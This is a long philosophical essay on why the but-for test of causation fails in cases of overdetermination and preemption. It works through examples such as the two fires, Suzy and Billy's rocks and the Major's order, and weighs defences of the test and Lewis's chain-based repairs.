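# Overdetermination and the but-for test: why human judgements of cause depart from counterfactual dependence

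## The but-for test and the cases it gets wrong

Under the but-for test, one event caused another only if the second would not have happened without the first. This is the main test of factual causation in the criminal and injury law of English-speaking countries, and since the 1970s many philosophers have tried to build a general theory of causation on the same idea. The test agrees with people's judgements about most everyday events, but it can fail when something else would have brought about the outcome anyway.

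Two fires start separately, merge in a field beside a farmhouse and burn it down. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so it would still have burned down if one of them had never started. So under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss of the house. Most people who hear the story say that both did, and courts hold both fire-setters liable.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it matters to them because a theory of causation that gets a house fire wrong may be wrong about causation generally. Lawyers have a more pressing reason to care, because courts must decide who pays for the damage. Psychologists later studied how people conclude that both fires were causes.

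### Particular causes, and what they need

The question about the farmhouse concerns two fires and one house on one afternoon. Actual causation (also called token or singular causation) is the relation between particular events that happened, as in "this spark caused this fire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts claims of this kind, such as "the drought caused the famine", with general claims, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes". Someone can accept the general claim about drowsy driving and still doubt that drowsiness caused last night's crash, because the brakes may have failed. The but-for test applies to claims about particular events, such as last night's crash.

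A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome does not occur without it, and sufficient if the outcome is bound to occur once the condition is in place. Oxygen is necessary for a match to light but far from sufficient, since matches sit in oxygen for years without lighting. Striking the match is not strictly sufficient either, because a wet match will not light. When people call an event sufficient, they nearly always mean sufficient given everything else that was true at the time. In that sense, each fire was sufficient to destroy the farmhouse, given the dry grass, the wind and the absence of a fire engine.

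Necessity also depends on the circumstances. Houses can burn down without arson, so arson is not necessary for house fires in general. But on a day with no lightning and no faulty wiring, an arsonist's match may well have been necessary for a particular fire. The but-for test requires this local kind of necessity, so lawyers sometimes call it the necessary condition test, or use the Latin *sine qua non*, "without which not". Neither fire at the farmhouse passes the test, because the circumstances of each included the other.

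### Three versions of one idea

The philosophical version of the test goes back to David Hume. In 1748 he defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then restated it "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

Hume's opening definition and his restatement of it are not equivalent. The definition is about regularity, or what always follows what, while the restatement is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would have gone if something had been different. In the farmhouse case, fire A fits only the definition. Fires of that size, in those conditions, are always followed by the destruction of the house, but the house would have burned without fire A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001),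 it is hard to understand how Hume could have confused the two, and he never developed the counterfactual idea. The empiricists who came after him didn't either, largely because they found talk of unrealised possibilities too obscure to explain anything.

In the early 1970s, logicians worked out a precise account of what makes counterfactuals true. David Lewis, an American philosopher who had done much of that work, published a counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. The theory is based on a relation between events that philosophers now usually call counterfactual dependence. When two distinct events *c* and *e* both occurred, *e* depends on *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred.

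The requirement that cause and effect be "distinct" rules out some absurd results. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry"; it was part of doing so. Collins, Hall and Paul give a similar example in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, in which a woman shuts a door by slamming it. She could not have slammed the door without shutting it, yet the shutting did not cause the slamming. So cause and effect must be different events, neither may be part of the other, and neither may imply the other. Fire A and the collapse of the farmhouse clearly meet all three conditions.

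Lawyers reached the same idea independently. They conventionally divide causation into cause in fact, which the but-for test addresses, and proximate or legal cause, which concerns whether a factual cause was too remote, too freakish or too coincidental for liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the division with the English case of *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die. Without the stabbing she would have needed no treatment, so the stabbing passes the but-for test. Whether her refusal should relieve the attacker of responsibility for her death is a question of proximate cause.

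The but-for test is appealing because people who want to explain a death, or blame someone for it, usually want to know whether the accused made a difference. If the victim would have died at the same moment and in the same way anyway, it can seem that the accused made no difference.

### How to work out what would have happened

Nobody can rerun the afternoon without fire A, so the but-for test needs a method for working out what would have happened. Collins et al. start with the complete state of the world at the time of the supposed cause. They change that state only where the event occurred, and only enough to prevent the event, then let the altered state develop according to the actual laws of nature. If the effect still occurs, it did not depend on the event.

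Suppose a walker drops a lit cigarette in the grass at two o'clock, and by four the farmhouse is ash. The method changes the state of the world at two o'clock so that the cigarette lands in a puddle, leaves the wind, the grass and the house as they were, and runs the afternoon forward. The house is still standing at four, so its destruction depended on the dropped cigarette. The method gives a different answer if a second fire, fire B, is already burning a mile away at two o'clock. Because the method changes nothing outside the place where the cigarette fell, fire B still reaches the house, and the destruction does not depend on the cigarette.

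The but-for test must hold the past fixed, and Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, explains why with a barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings on a storm. Someone might reason that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure could not have been low, and so there would have been no storm. This reasoning, which philosophers call backtracking, runs from the barometer back to its cause and then forward to the storm, and it would make the barometer's fall a cause of the storm. Lewis grants that people sometimes talk this way and that it is acceptable English, but he excludes it when the subject is causation. With the past held fixed, the pressure stays low, the barometer does not fall, and the storm still arrives, so the barometer's fall does not count as a cause. Strictly speaking, a barometer that stays up in low pressure violates a law of nature, and Lewis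 accepts a small "miracle" of that kind in order to keep the past fixed.

When we ask what would have happened without fire A, the method keeps the grass dry, because it was dry before either fire began. Otherwise, a prosecutor could use the but-for test to convict the person who set fire A, by arguing that if fire A had not started, the grass must have been damp, and so fire B would not have started either.

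The but-for test involves imagining that an event did not happen, but it does not specify what happened instead. Lewis wanted to imagine the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history", not replaced by the nearest possible substitute. If we replaced fire A with an almost identical fire starting a yard to the left, the house would still burn, and by this method almost nothing would ever depend on anything. Collins and colleagues doubt that Lewis's phrase settles much about what to imagine instead. If two people talked from noon until half past, it is unclear whether not having that conversation means talking about something else, talking an hour later, or sitting in silence. In practice people assume whatever would be normal. They imagine that a person who does not throw a rock just stands there, and that a field that does not catch fire stays a field. These defaults are good enough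 for the cases below, but a definition of causation would need a more exact account.

### Either is enough, or both are needed

The structure of the farmhouse case fits in one line. Let A stand for whether fire A occurs, B for whether fire B occurs, and E for whether the house burns down. Then

E = A or B.

This is an either-is-enough structure: the effect occurs if at least one of the candidate causes does. Now shrink both fires and put a wide ditch in front of the house, so that neither fire could have jumped the ditch alone but the two together can. The equation becomes

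E = A and B,

a both-are-needed structure. Psychologists call the "or" structure disjunctive and the "and" structure conjunctive. An equation like these, together with the variables in it, is a causal model in its simplest form.

| Fire A | Fire B | House, if either fire is enough | House, if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| burns | burns | destroyed | destroyed |
| removed | burns | destroyed | stands |
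| burns | removed | destroyed | stands |
| removed | removed | stands | stands |

The top row shows what happened. The but-for test for each fire compares that row with the row that removes only that fire. Where either fire is enough, the house is still destroyed when one fire is removed, so the test counts neither as a cause, even though removing both would save the house. Where both fires are needed, removing either one saves the house, so the test counts each as a cause, in agreement with ordinary opinion.

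Comparing the columns shows that a fire can stop being a cause under the but-for test even though the fire itself has not changed. When two small fires can jump the ditch only together, fire A is a cause of the damage to the house. If fire B is large enough to jump the ditch alone, fire A is no longer a cause, although it burns the same grass, joins fire B at the same spot and sends the same heat across the ditch. If fire A is also large enough to jump the ditch alone, neither fire is a cause, so if two arsonists had each set one of the fires, neither would count as having caused the damage.

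### Overdetermination

Lewis calls it redundant causation when two potential causes of an effect are both present and either alone would have been followed by the effect, so that the effect depends on neither. The term extends naturally to any case in which the effect would have occurred even without one of its apparent causes. People's judgements about these cases vary a good deal, although the but-for test gives nearly the same answer in all of them.

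In overdetermination, each candidate is enough to produce the effect, each runs to completion, and nothing gives one a better claim than the other to be the cause. Besides the fires, the standard example is a window that two vandals break with two rocks. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, specifies that the rocks strike at the same instant and that neither knocks the other off course. Andreas and Guenther (2022) use a simpler example in which two neurons fire and a signal from either one is enough to make a third fire. In all of these cases, each candidate fails the but-for test.

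The common verdict is that each throw was a cause of the window breaking, and Schaffer defends it. He imagines one of the vandals telling the court that he cannot be blamed because he did not do it, and doubts that the judge would accept this. This is good evidence about blame but weaker evidence about causation, because a judge might have other reasons for refusing to let a rock-thrower off. Schaffer also appeals to explanation and prediction. Learning that one rock hit the window explains why it broke, even to someone who never hears about the other rock, and a person who knew of only one throw could have predicted the breakage.

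Lewis was less sure whether each candidate was a cause or only the combination was. He thought theories of causation should be tested against clear opinions, so he set the symmetrical cases aside as poor tests. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other authors do treat overdetermination as a counterexample to the view that causes must make a but-for difference.

Schaffer argues that overdetermination need not be rare, because a single object can produce it. When one large rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have broken it without the other. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had already made the point with a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut, where much of the hammer was more than the chestnut required. Jaegwon Kim argued that two rocks could hit a window at once only through a conspiracy or an extraordinary coincidence, but the two halves of one rock arrive together because they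 are joined. If Schaffer is right, almost any cause that is stronger than it needs to be contains parts that the but-for test leaves out.

### Preemption

In other cases, known as preemption, one candidate cause produces the effect and so stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Opinion about these cases is far more settled.

Two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. The woman fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, lowers his rifle. If she had not fired, her partner would have, and the dictator would still have died, so under the but-for test she did not cause the death. The test also implies, correctly, that her partner did not cause it, but this means that neither assassin did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation describes a nearly universal verdict that a preempting event,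 such as the woman's shot, is a cause. It names two dissenters, Beckers and Vennekens.

Philosophers call this early preemption, because the backup drops out before the effect occurs. Once the partner has given up, and while the bullet is still in the air, the death depends on that bullet alone.

In late preemption, only the effect itself cuts off the backup cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle had been a moment earlier. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. Yet people say that her throw was a cause and Billy's was not. Nothing stopped Billy or deflected his rock, which failed to break the bottle only because the bottle had already shattered.

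Late preemption is common in medicine. A woman with a terminal illness dies because a clerical error leads her doctors to give her too much morphine. She would have died of the illness later if the morphine had not killed her. A preempting cause can also delay death. Suppose chemotherapy weakens a man's immune system, and he catches flu and dies of pneumonia in February. Without the treatment, his cancer would have killed him in January. The treatment helped to cause his death and also postponed it. The dates could also be changed so that he would have died at exactly the same time either way.

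Jonathan Schaffer introduced a third kind, trumping, in 2000. In Lewis's version, a Major and a Sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers, who know they must obey the higher rank if orders conflict, hear both and advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept silent, so under the but-for test neither order caused the advance. Schaffer and Lewis both say that the Major's order caused it and the Sergeant's did not.

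Trumping differs from other kinds of preemption in that nothing seems to interrupt the backup cause. The soldiers hear the Sergeant's order as surely as they hear the Major's. Lewis admits that hearing a Major might somehow block the Sergeant's signal in a soldier's brain, and nobody knows whether it does. So he also describes a world where magic works at a distance, with no intermediate steps to interrupt, and where the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn the prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell in the evening, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. By the laws of that world, Merlin's spell caused the change. But a verdict that rests on invented laws of magic gives a theory little support, and the soldiers' case is less clear than the case of the bottle. Someone could reasonably hold that the soldiers advanced because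 of both orders.

If the only variables are the two candidate causes and the effect, every example of overdetermination and preemption so far has the same equation, E = A or B. The effect occurs if at least one candidate is present, and in every example both are. The farmhouse table would therefore also fit the assassins, the rocks and the shouted orders, with new labels. The but-for test only compares rows of the table, so it answers "no" for both candidates every time. People answer "yes" for both fires, but "yes" for Suzy and "no" for Billy.

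No rule that uses only the rows of such a table can therefore match common opinion in every case. A and B play identical parts in the equation, so any such rule must treat them alike, but people judge that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. The most obvious replacement for the but-for test, which counts anything sufficient for the effect as a cause, has the same problem. It gives the right answer for the two fires but wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause of the shattering. Lewis faulted both rules for treating the preempting cause and its backup alike. The difference between Suzy and Billy must come from something outside the table, perhaps from what happened between the throws and the shattering.

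### Votes and wounds

In two further kinds of case at least one apparent cause is neither necessary nor sufficient. A committee of three needs two votes to pass a motion, and all three members vote for it. Take away any one vote and the motion passes with the other two. The but-for test therefore gives the result that no member's vote was a cause of the motion's passing. Most people would say that each vote was. The equation now is

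E = (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C),

and it defeats the sufficiency rule too, because one vote alone passes nothing. The motion has no shortage of support, and yet neither rule finds a single cause among the votes.

The but-for test also gives a disputed result when a minor wound accompanies a mortal one. Suppose one attacker stabs a man in the chest, which would kill him within the hour, and another cuts his arm, which would not be fatal on its own. He bleeds to death from both wounds. Without the chest wound he would have lived, so it is a cause under the test, and everyone agrees. Without the cut he would still have died, so the cut is not a cause under the test. Some people feel that the cut helped to cause his death by adding to the bleeding, while others regard it as an extra injury that played no real part. Courts have been inconsistent about such minor contributions.

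The but-for test may be right about the arm, but it cannot capture what the disagreement is about. It treats the cut the same as the victim's sunburn, even though some of the blood he lost came from the cut and none came from the sunburn.

The test can also count too many things as causes. Without oxygen in the air the match would not have lit, and without the arsonist's grandparents there would have been no arsonist, but hardly anyone would name either as a cause of the fire.

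### The puzzle as an argument

The trouble with the two fires fits into four short steps.

1. An event caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it.
2. The house would have burned down without fire A, and it would have burned down without fire B.
3. So fire A did not cause the house to burn down, and neither did fire B.
4. Yet the fires burned the house down.

Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3. Step 1 is plausible because there is usually no backup, so whatever caused the outcome was also necessary for it. Lewis once thought that causation was just dependence. He later came to think that dependence between distinct events, properly understood, is sufficient for causation but not necessary, which would make step 1 false.

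Step 2 relies on a rough description of the outcome. The house would have burned down without fire A, but it is less obvious that it would have burned down in the same way, at the same minute and from the same side.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other only if we add that when two fires burn down a house, at least one of them caused it to burn down. Some theories reject this seemingly undeniable premise and count only the pair of fires as a cause, while others count each fire. Someone who counts only the pair can accept all four steps. The last row of the farmhouse table supports this view, since the house's destruction depends on the two fires taken together.

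The same argument is harder to answer in the bottle case. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so by step 1 her throw did not cause the shattering. We can't plausibly reply that they broke it together, because Billy's rock never touched it.

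## Three ways to defend the but-for test

The four-step argument about the farmhouse causes trouble only if we accept every step, and defenders of the but-for test have challenged it in three places. Some say this particular burning would not have happened without fire A. Some say the two fires caused the burning together and neither caused it alone. Others accept that neither fire was a cause and try to explain why that sounds so wrong.

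### Describing the effect more finely

Everyone dies eventually, so Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, would have died at some time even if he had not been hanged. Yet nobody denies that the hanging caused his death. Lewis, who uses the example, explains that without the hanging Kelly would have died a different death. The same could be true of the farmhouse. Without fire A it would still have burned, but perhaps ten minutes later, from the east side only and with less heat. If "the effect" means the burning exactly as it happened, at that minute and in that manner, then it depended on fire A and, for the same reason, on fire B. Step 2 of the puzzle is then false, and both fires pass the test.

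Philosophers call an event fragile if a small change in when or how it occurred would have made it a different event. In 1979 Martin Bunzl argued that overdetermination cannot occur if events are fragile enough. As Schaffer reports the argument, when two rocks strike a window together, each affects how it shatters, so each is as necessary for that exact shattering as oxygen is for the lighting of a match.

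The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, relies on a but-for test. Its official commentary defends the test in the case of a victim who receives mortal blows from two independent attackers. It recommends describing the result as death from two mortal blows, not simply as death. If either attacker had been absent, the victim would not have died from two mortal blows, so each attacker's blow passes the test.

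This solution includes the causes in the description of the effect. To say that the man died from two blows, we must already have decided that both blows killed him, which is what the test was supposed to determine. If he died wearing a hat, his death in a hat would not have happened but for the hatter, so the test would count the hatter as a cause. A lawyer who wants to keep the blows in the description and leave out the hat seems to need an opinion about causes already.

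Times and places are safer details to add, because an investigator can record them without knowing what caused the fire. But almost everything affects them slightly. Suppose a man eats dinner and then takes poison. The food slows the poison's passage into his blood, and he dies a little later than he would have on an empty stomach. Lewis points out that this exact death depended on the dinner as well as the poison, so under the but-for test the dinner helped to cause it. A distant planet would likewise be a cause of the shattered bottle, since its gravity very slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock.

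We could decide to ignore negligible differences, as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. But some events that we don't want to count as causes make large differences. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, describes a forest where heavy rain falls in April and electrical storms follow in May and June. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. With it, the forest does not catch fire until June. If a fire's exact time is essential to it, the June fire would not have happened without the April rain, so by the but-for test the rain caused the fire. Bennett thinks no theory should persuade us that delaying a fire, by a month or even a minute, causes it.

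People are much more willing to accept causes that bring an outcome forward than causes that delay it. Lightning causes a forest fire even if a later storm would have burned the same trees. This suggests amending the test to assume that an event could have happened earlier than it did, but not later. The lightning then counts as a cause of the fire, but the rain that delayed the fire does not.

Bennett shows that the patch leads to a contradiction. Suppose a man standing on a wall kicks a pebble off it, just before a demolition ball would have knocked it off. His kick caused the fall, so by the but-for test that fall would not have happened without the kick. The slightly later fall that the ball would have produced must then be a different event. Now suppose instead that a friend pushes him, the kick misses, and the ball knocks the pebble down. The push did not cause the fall, so by the same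 test the fall would have happened without the push. The slightly earlier fall that the kick would have produced must then be the same event. Both stories involve the same two possible falls, so the patch implies that they are different events and also that they are the same event.

Lewis also objected that fragility conflicts with ordinary speech. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it because he wanted that very event to take place. If events were fragile, nobody could postpone anything, since an event held at a different time would be a different event. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility, Influence and Intrinsicality*, finds Lewis's criticisms of fragility unpersuasive. A defender could use a strict standard of event identity for causal questions and a looser one for arranging seminars, but that answer doesn't solve the problems raised by the dinner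 and the rain.

In some cases, no amount of detail helps. Suppose a stone wall with one narrow gap shields the farmhouse. The two fires merge in front of the wall, and either alone would push as much flame through the gap as it can hold. The house then burns at the same minute, from the same side and with the same heat whether there is one fire or two. Removing fire A changes no detail of the burning, so fire A fails even the strictest version of the test. Schaffer gives a purer case, in which two wizards cast spells that turn a prince into a frog at midnight. Either spell alone would have produced exactly the same frog at the same time. I doubt anyone who blames both fires would change their mind on hearing about the gap. If I'm right, the small differences were not their reason for calling each fire a cause.

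### Treating the pair as the cause

Schaffer uses the name "collectivism" for the view that overdetermining events cause their effect only together. This view keeps the but-for test but applies it to groups of events. The house stands if we remove both fires, so the pair passes the test although neither fire passes alone. Mackie and Lewis both favored this view at one time, for theoretical reasons. In 2015 Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, proposed a definition of cause that also makes the pair the cause.

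A group can pass the test even if it includes irrelevant members. If we remove fire A, fire B and the farmer's sneeze that morning, the house stands, so a group that includes the sneeze passes. The natural remedy is to count only minimal groups, meaning those that would fail the test if they lost any member. This excludes the sneeze, but it gives strange results when there are many candidates. Suppose all nine members of a committee vote for a motion that needs five votes. The motion fails only if at least five of them change their votes, so every group of five votes is a minimal group, and there are 126 such groups. A collectivist then has to say that the motion's passing had 126 overlapping causes and that no individual vote was one of them.

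Schaffer defends the opposite view, individualism, which holds that each overdetermining event is a cause in its own right. He starts from the uses people have for causes, which include predicting, explaining and controlling events and assigning blame. Either rock can be used to predict or explain the window's breaking, and a court would blame either vandal. As for control, Schaffer observes that the window would have broken sooner if one vandal had thrown faster, and more violently if he had thrown harder.

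This defence has to rely heavily on control, because Billy's throw is just as good for prediction. Someone who saw only Billy throw could have predicted that the bottle would shatter, yet Billy did not shatter it. Control does separate him from the two vandals, since small adjustments to his throw would have made no difference to the shattering. But it relies on small differences in timing and manner, as the finer description of the effect does, and it fails in the same case. When the gap in the wall is already full of flame, a slightly larger or smaller fire A would have burned the house in exactly the same way.

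D. H. Mellor, a collectivist, argued that causes must raise the probability of their effects, and that one rock cannot do this when another has already made the breakage certain. Schaffer replies with a case of preemption. A bold vandal with a weak arm throws first, which stops a stronger but more timid companion from throwing. The weak throw lowers the chance that the window will break, yet it causes the breakage. So Mellor's requirement is wrong about preemption, and Schaffer sees no reason to trust it about overdetermination.

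Schaffer next argues that an unbroken process runs from each vandal's throw, through the flight of the rock, into the glass. He proposes that an earlier, distinct event is a cause if a complete process links it to the effect and that process would not have occurred without that event. Each rock and each fire meets this condition, but Billy's throw does not, because the process it began never reached an intact bottle.

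The Sergeant is a harder case for this condition. If a process is just a physical sequence of sound, hearing and movement, his order seems to meet the condition, because the soldiers hear it, yet Schaffer does not count it as a cause. Schaffer prefers to define processes as sequences of events that follow laws. The order may fail on that definition, because the soldiers follow a rule that favours the higher rank. The argument from processes is therefore strong for fires and rocks, where nobody disputes what the process is, and less decisive for orders and votes.

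Collectivists also need to explain what each rock did. If neither rock did anything to the window, it is a mystery how the two broke it together. If each rock caused part of the shattering by supplying part of the force, that part was enough to break the window alone, and Schaffer finds it hard to understand how something that did so much could fail to be a cause. A collectivist might accept that each rock supplied part of the force but distinguish contributing to an effect from causing it, as some lawyers do.

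The last of Schaffer's four arguments is about wording. We are likely to think of nine causes if we hear that nine riflemen shot a prisoner, but of one if we hear that a firing squad shot him. Schaffer relies on his own sense of the cases and gives no survey results. An individualist can explain why we think of one cause by saying that talk of the squad makes the squad the topic, so we pass over the individual shots, as we pass over the gunpowder, without denying that they were causes. Mellor suggested that we think of nine because each shot would have been enough by itself, which misleads us into calling each one a cause. But Billy's throw would also have been enough by itself, and hardly anyone is misled into calling it a cause. I think this is the best of the four arguments, since it shows that people respond to something more than sufficiency when they call each shot a cause.

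Collectivism has a practical problem too. Schaffer quotes the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, who observed that unless people act in concert, the law must establish the responsibility of each separately. Two strangers who set separate fires did not act in concert, so a court that finds that the pair destroyed the house must still determine whether each of them is responsible.

### Leaving the matter indeterminate

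Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, rejects the choice between individualism and collectivism. In his view there is no fact about whether fire A caused the loss of the house, or about whether fire B did, but it is definitely true that the presence of one fire or the other caused it.

Swanson introduces the idea with a sports example. Al plays for the Angels and Betty plays for the Brewers, and a third team wins the championship. If Al and Betty had been teammates, their team would have won, but nothing settles which team that would have been. Their being on different teams made a difference to one team's loss, but it is wrong to say that it caused both losses and arbitrary to pick one. Swanson concludes that it is indeterminate whether it caused the Angels to lose, and indeterminate whether it caused the Brewers to lose.

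Swanson objects that individualism makes overdetermination look too much like ordinary joint causation. An individualist calls each fire a cause whether the fires are small and can cross the ditch only together or large enough to cross alone. But stopping one fire would have saved the house only if they were small. Swanson wants the causal verdict itself to reflect this difference. He also warns against calling the large fires, or votes in a landslide, "partial" causes, because that term suits the small fires, neither of which could have crossed alone.

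The sporting story does not carry over easily to the farmhouse. Al and Betty could have been together on only one team, so their separation could have deprived only one team of the title. Nothing similar prevents both fires from being causes. An individualist can also mark the difference that worries Swanson without building it into the word "cause", by saying that each large fire was a cause and adding that stopping one of them would not have saved the house.

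### Accepting that neither fire was a cause

One way to accept the verdict is to refuse, as Lewis did, to use symmetrical cases as tests, so that the two fires cannot count against a theory. He insisted only that nobody may call one fire a cause and deny that the other is. The but-for test meets that requirement because it treats the fires alike.

Lewis has some support among philosophers. Schaffer lists four theorists who find it intuitive that each event is a cause and three, including Lewis, who find the question unclear. Surveys of ordinary speakers support him less, since people tend to call each event a cause. His policy is also harder to follow in court than in philosophy, because a judge who finds the case unclear still has to decide it.

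Robert Stevens, a scholar of private law, has suggested a way to keep a strict notion of causation and still hold people responsible. According to Western Law's *Stevens Lectures on Causation and Contribution*, a notice of a lecture he gave in Canada, he mainly argued that the law sometimes bases responsibility on causation and sometimes on contribution, and that recognising both is better than explaining everything as causation. On this approach, each voter in a landslide contributes to the result without causing it, because the result would have been the same without that vote. Each arsonist likewise contributed to destroying the farmhouse, so a court could make both pay.

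The distinction between causing and contributing fits how people talk about elections. Someone whose candidate wins by a million votes may be happy to have contributed but reluctant to claim to have caused the victory. But contribution needs a different test, because the landslide voter and both arsonists fail the but-for test. If contributing means supplying some of what actually brought the outcome about, it is very close to what other people mean by causation. The defender has then kept the but-for test as an account of the word "cause" by classifying most of the difficult cases as contribution.

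### Whether any of the replies works for Suzy and Billy

People are so sure about the bottle that defending the but-for test here requires more than showing that the case is debatable.

Describing the effect more finely works best. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, when Billy's rock arrived, and probably in a slightly different way. Without Billy's throw, it would have shattered almost exactly as it did, but not quite, because his rock exerts a minute gravitational pull on Suzy's. That tiny difference would make Billy's throw a cause too, so Lewis compares the sizes of the differences. Suzy's throw usually makes a much larger difference to the shattering than Billy's does, even when both are small, and we speak as though the contrast were all or nothing. This works for the bottle but not for Merlin's morning spell, which preempts Morgana's evening one.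 Without Merlin's spell, the prince would still have turned into the same frog at the same midnight.

Psychologists have some evidence that people think in this fine-grained way. The experiments in *A question of detail* (2021) used preemption stories and varied whether the counterfactual question was about the specific event that happened or an outcome of that general kind. People's answers matched their choice of the actual cause when the question was about the specific event, and differed only when it was about the general kind. This is the best support for the reply, but the direction of explanation is uncertain. People may first decide that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and only then conclude that without her throw *that* shattering would not have happened.

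Collectivism handles preemption badly. The bottle survives if we remove both throws but shatters if we remove only one, so the minimal group consists of Suzy's throw and Billy's. The rule that excluded the farmer's sneeze therefore includes Billy's throw, which was only a preempted backup. Collectivism likewise implies that the assassin who fired killed the dictator jointly with the partner who lowered his rifle. A collectivist could exclude preempted events from the group, but would then need some other way to recognise them, which is most of the problem of preemption.

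Contribution at least distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, since her rock supplied the force that broke the glass and his supplied none. But anyone who keeps the but-for test for causation must still deny that Suzy caused the bottle to shatter. Lewis would not have accepted this, since her throw is clearly a cause.

Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* (2021), does accept it. He argues that people's judgements about preemption are less uniform than philosophers assume. He tested this by giving short stories to samples of about 40 people, who rated their agreement that one event caused, enabled or prevented another, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

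| Story | Backup | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorite shatters a window | A second meteorite was just behind it | 2.24 |
| A hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon, and a new guest uses it to get a free drink | The receptionist had plenty of other coupons | 5.59 |
| A fielder catches a baseball that was travelling towards the moon, and it does not reach the moon | Gravity would have brought it down | 5.80 |
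| A small country attacks first, and a war begins | A larger country was about to invade | 5.02 |
| Thunder ends a soccer match early, and the player who is winning easily becomes the victor | He needed only one more goal | 4.62 |

The respondents agreed that the meteorite broke the window, although the but-for test implies that it was not a cause. In the other four stories they tended to judge that the event was not a cause, which matches the test. Northcott holds that all five stories have the same causal structure, so a theory that fits people's verdict on the meteorite will not fit their verdicts on most of the others. He attributes the reversal to the framing of the stories, though he describes his evidence for this as preliminary. He keeps the simple test because it matches what scientists look for in controlled experiments. A rival definition by Brad Weslake, built to accommodate awkward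 judgements, takes three pages to state.

Northcott's results show that the but-for test sometimes matches people's judgements better than its rivals do. But a tally of the stories is weak evidence, because Northcott chose them and they may differ in more than framing. The baseball was never going to reach the moon, so the catch had no threat to remove. Northcott concedes that a theory based on physical connections would agree with people about that story. The new hotel guest was entitled to a free drink before anyone returned a coupon. Even if framing explains the reversal, the simple but-for test still implies that the first meteorite did not cause the window to shatter.

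Clarke, in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, gives defenders of the test a more general argument. He argues that no coherent theory can respect people's typical judgements about preemption as well as those about threat-and-saviour cases, in which an event creates a danger and also triggers whatever removes it. If he is right, every theory of causation has to overrule some firm judgements, so overruling the one about Suzy does not by itself refute the but-for test. But much of the test's appeal comes from its agreement with people's judgements about everyday events, and defenders have less right to rely on those judgements if they discount the one about Suzy.

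## David Lewis's repairs: chains, matching processes and influence

Lewis accepted the judgement that Suzy broke the bottle, but he thought that rival theories faced worse difficulties than a counterfactual theory did. He therefore kept counterfactual dependence and proposed three definitions of causation based on it, in 1973, 1986 and 2000.

### Chains of dependence

In the 1973 theory, a causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events in which each event depends counterfactually on the one before it. One event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second. When an effect depends directly on its cause, the two form a chain with a single link, so the theory still counts everything that passes the but-for test as a cause, and it adds causes that the test misses.

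In the case of the two assassins, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the woman's bullet in mid-flight as the middle event. The bullet depends on her shot, because without the shot it would not have been in the air. The dictator's death depends on the bullet, because her partner has already lowered his rifle by then, and the dictator would survive if the bullet were removed. The shot therefore caused the death, even though the death does not depend directly on the shot.

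The second link holds only because Lewis ruled out backtracking. When we suppose that the bullet is not in the air, we hold the past fixed, so the woman has still fired, her partner has still stood down, and the dictator survives. If backtracking were allowed, someone could argue that without a bullet in the air the woman can't have fired, so her partner would have fired instead and the dictator would have died anyway.

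No chain leads from the partner to the death. He took aim, saw her fire and lowered his rifle. Her bullet still kills the dictator if we remove any one of these events.

The method fails in Suzy's case. Her rock's flight depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on that flight, because Billy's rock is also in the air and would break the bottle a moment later. Choosing a later middle event doesn't help, because even if Suzy's rock were removed a centimetre from the glass, Billy's would still be on course. Only the shattering prevents Billy's rock from breaking the bottle, so no middle event can link Suzy's throw to the shattering.

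Orders raise the same difficulty if nothing interrupts the backup. If any stage of the Major's influence on the soldiers were removed, the Sergeant's order would still move them, so on the chain analysis neither order caused the advance. If hearing the Major blocks the Sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain, the case becomes early preemption, and a chain runs from the Major's order through the brain events that follow the block. Merlin's magic has no intermediate steps, so no chain can be built.

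Whether each fire was a cause of the farmhouse's destruction depends on whether the merged fire would have been the same event without one of them. The house would have survived without the merged fire, so its destruction depended on that fire. But without fire A, fire B alone would have reached the same spot. If that would have been the same event on a smaller scale, the merged fire did not depend on fire A, and neither fire was a cause. If it would have been a different event, both were causes. Lewis came to think that such questions have no definite answer, and his last theory avoids them.

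### Causes of causes

Defining causation by chains makes it transitive, so if *c* caused *d* and *d* caused *e*, then *c* caused *e*. This fits how people often defend causal claims. Someone who blames a drought for a war will point to failed harvests, then hunger, then unrest. Collins and colleagues observe that if causation were only sometimes transitive, we would have to check whether every link in such a story was the kind that allows the inference.

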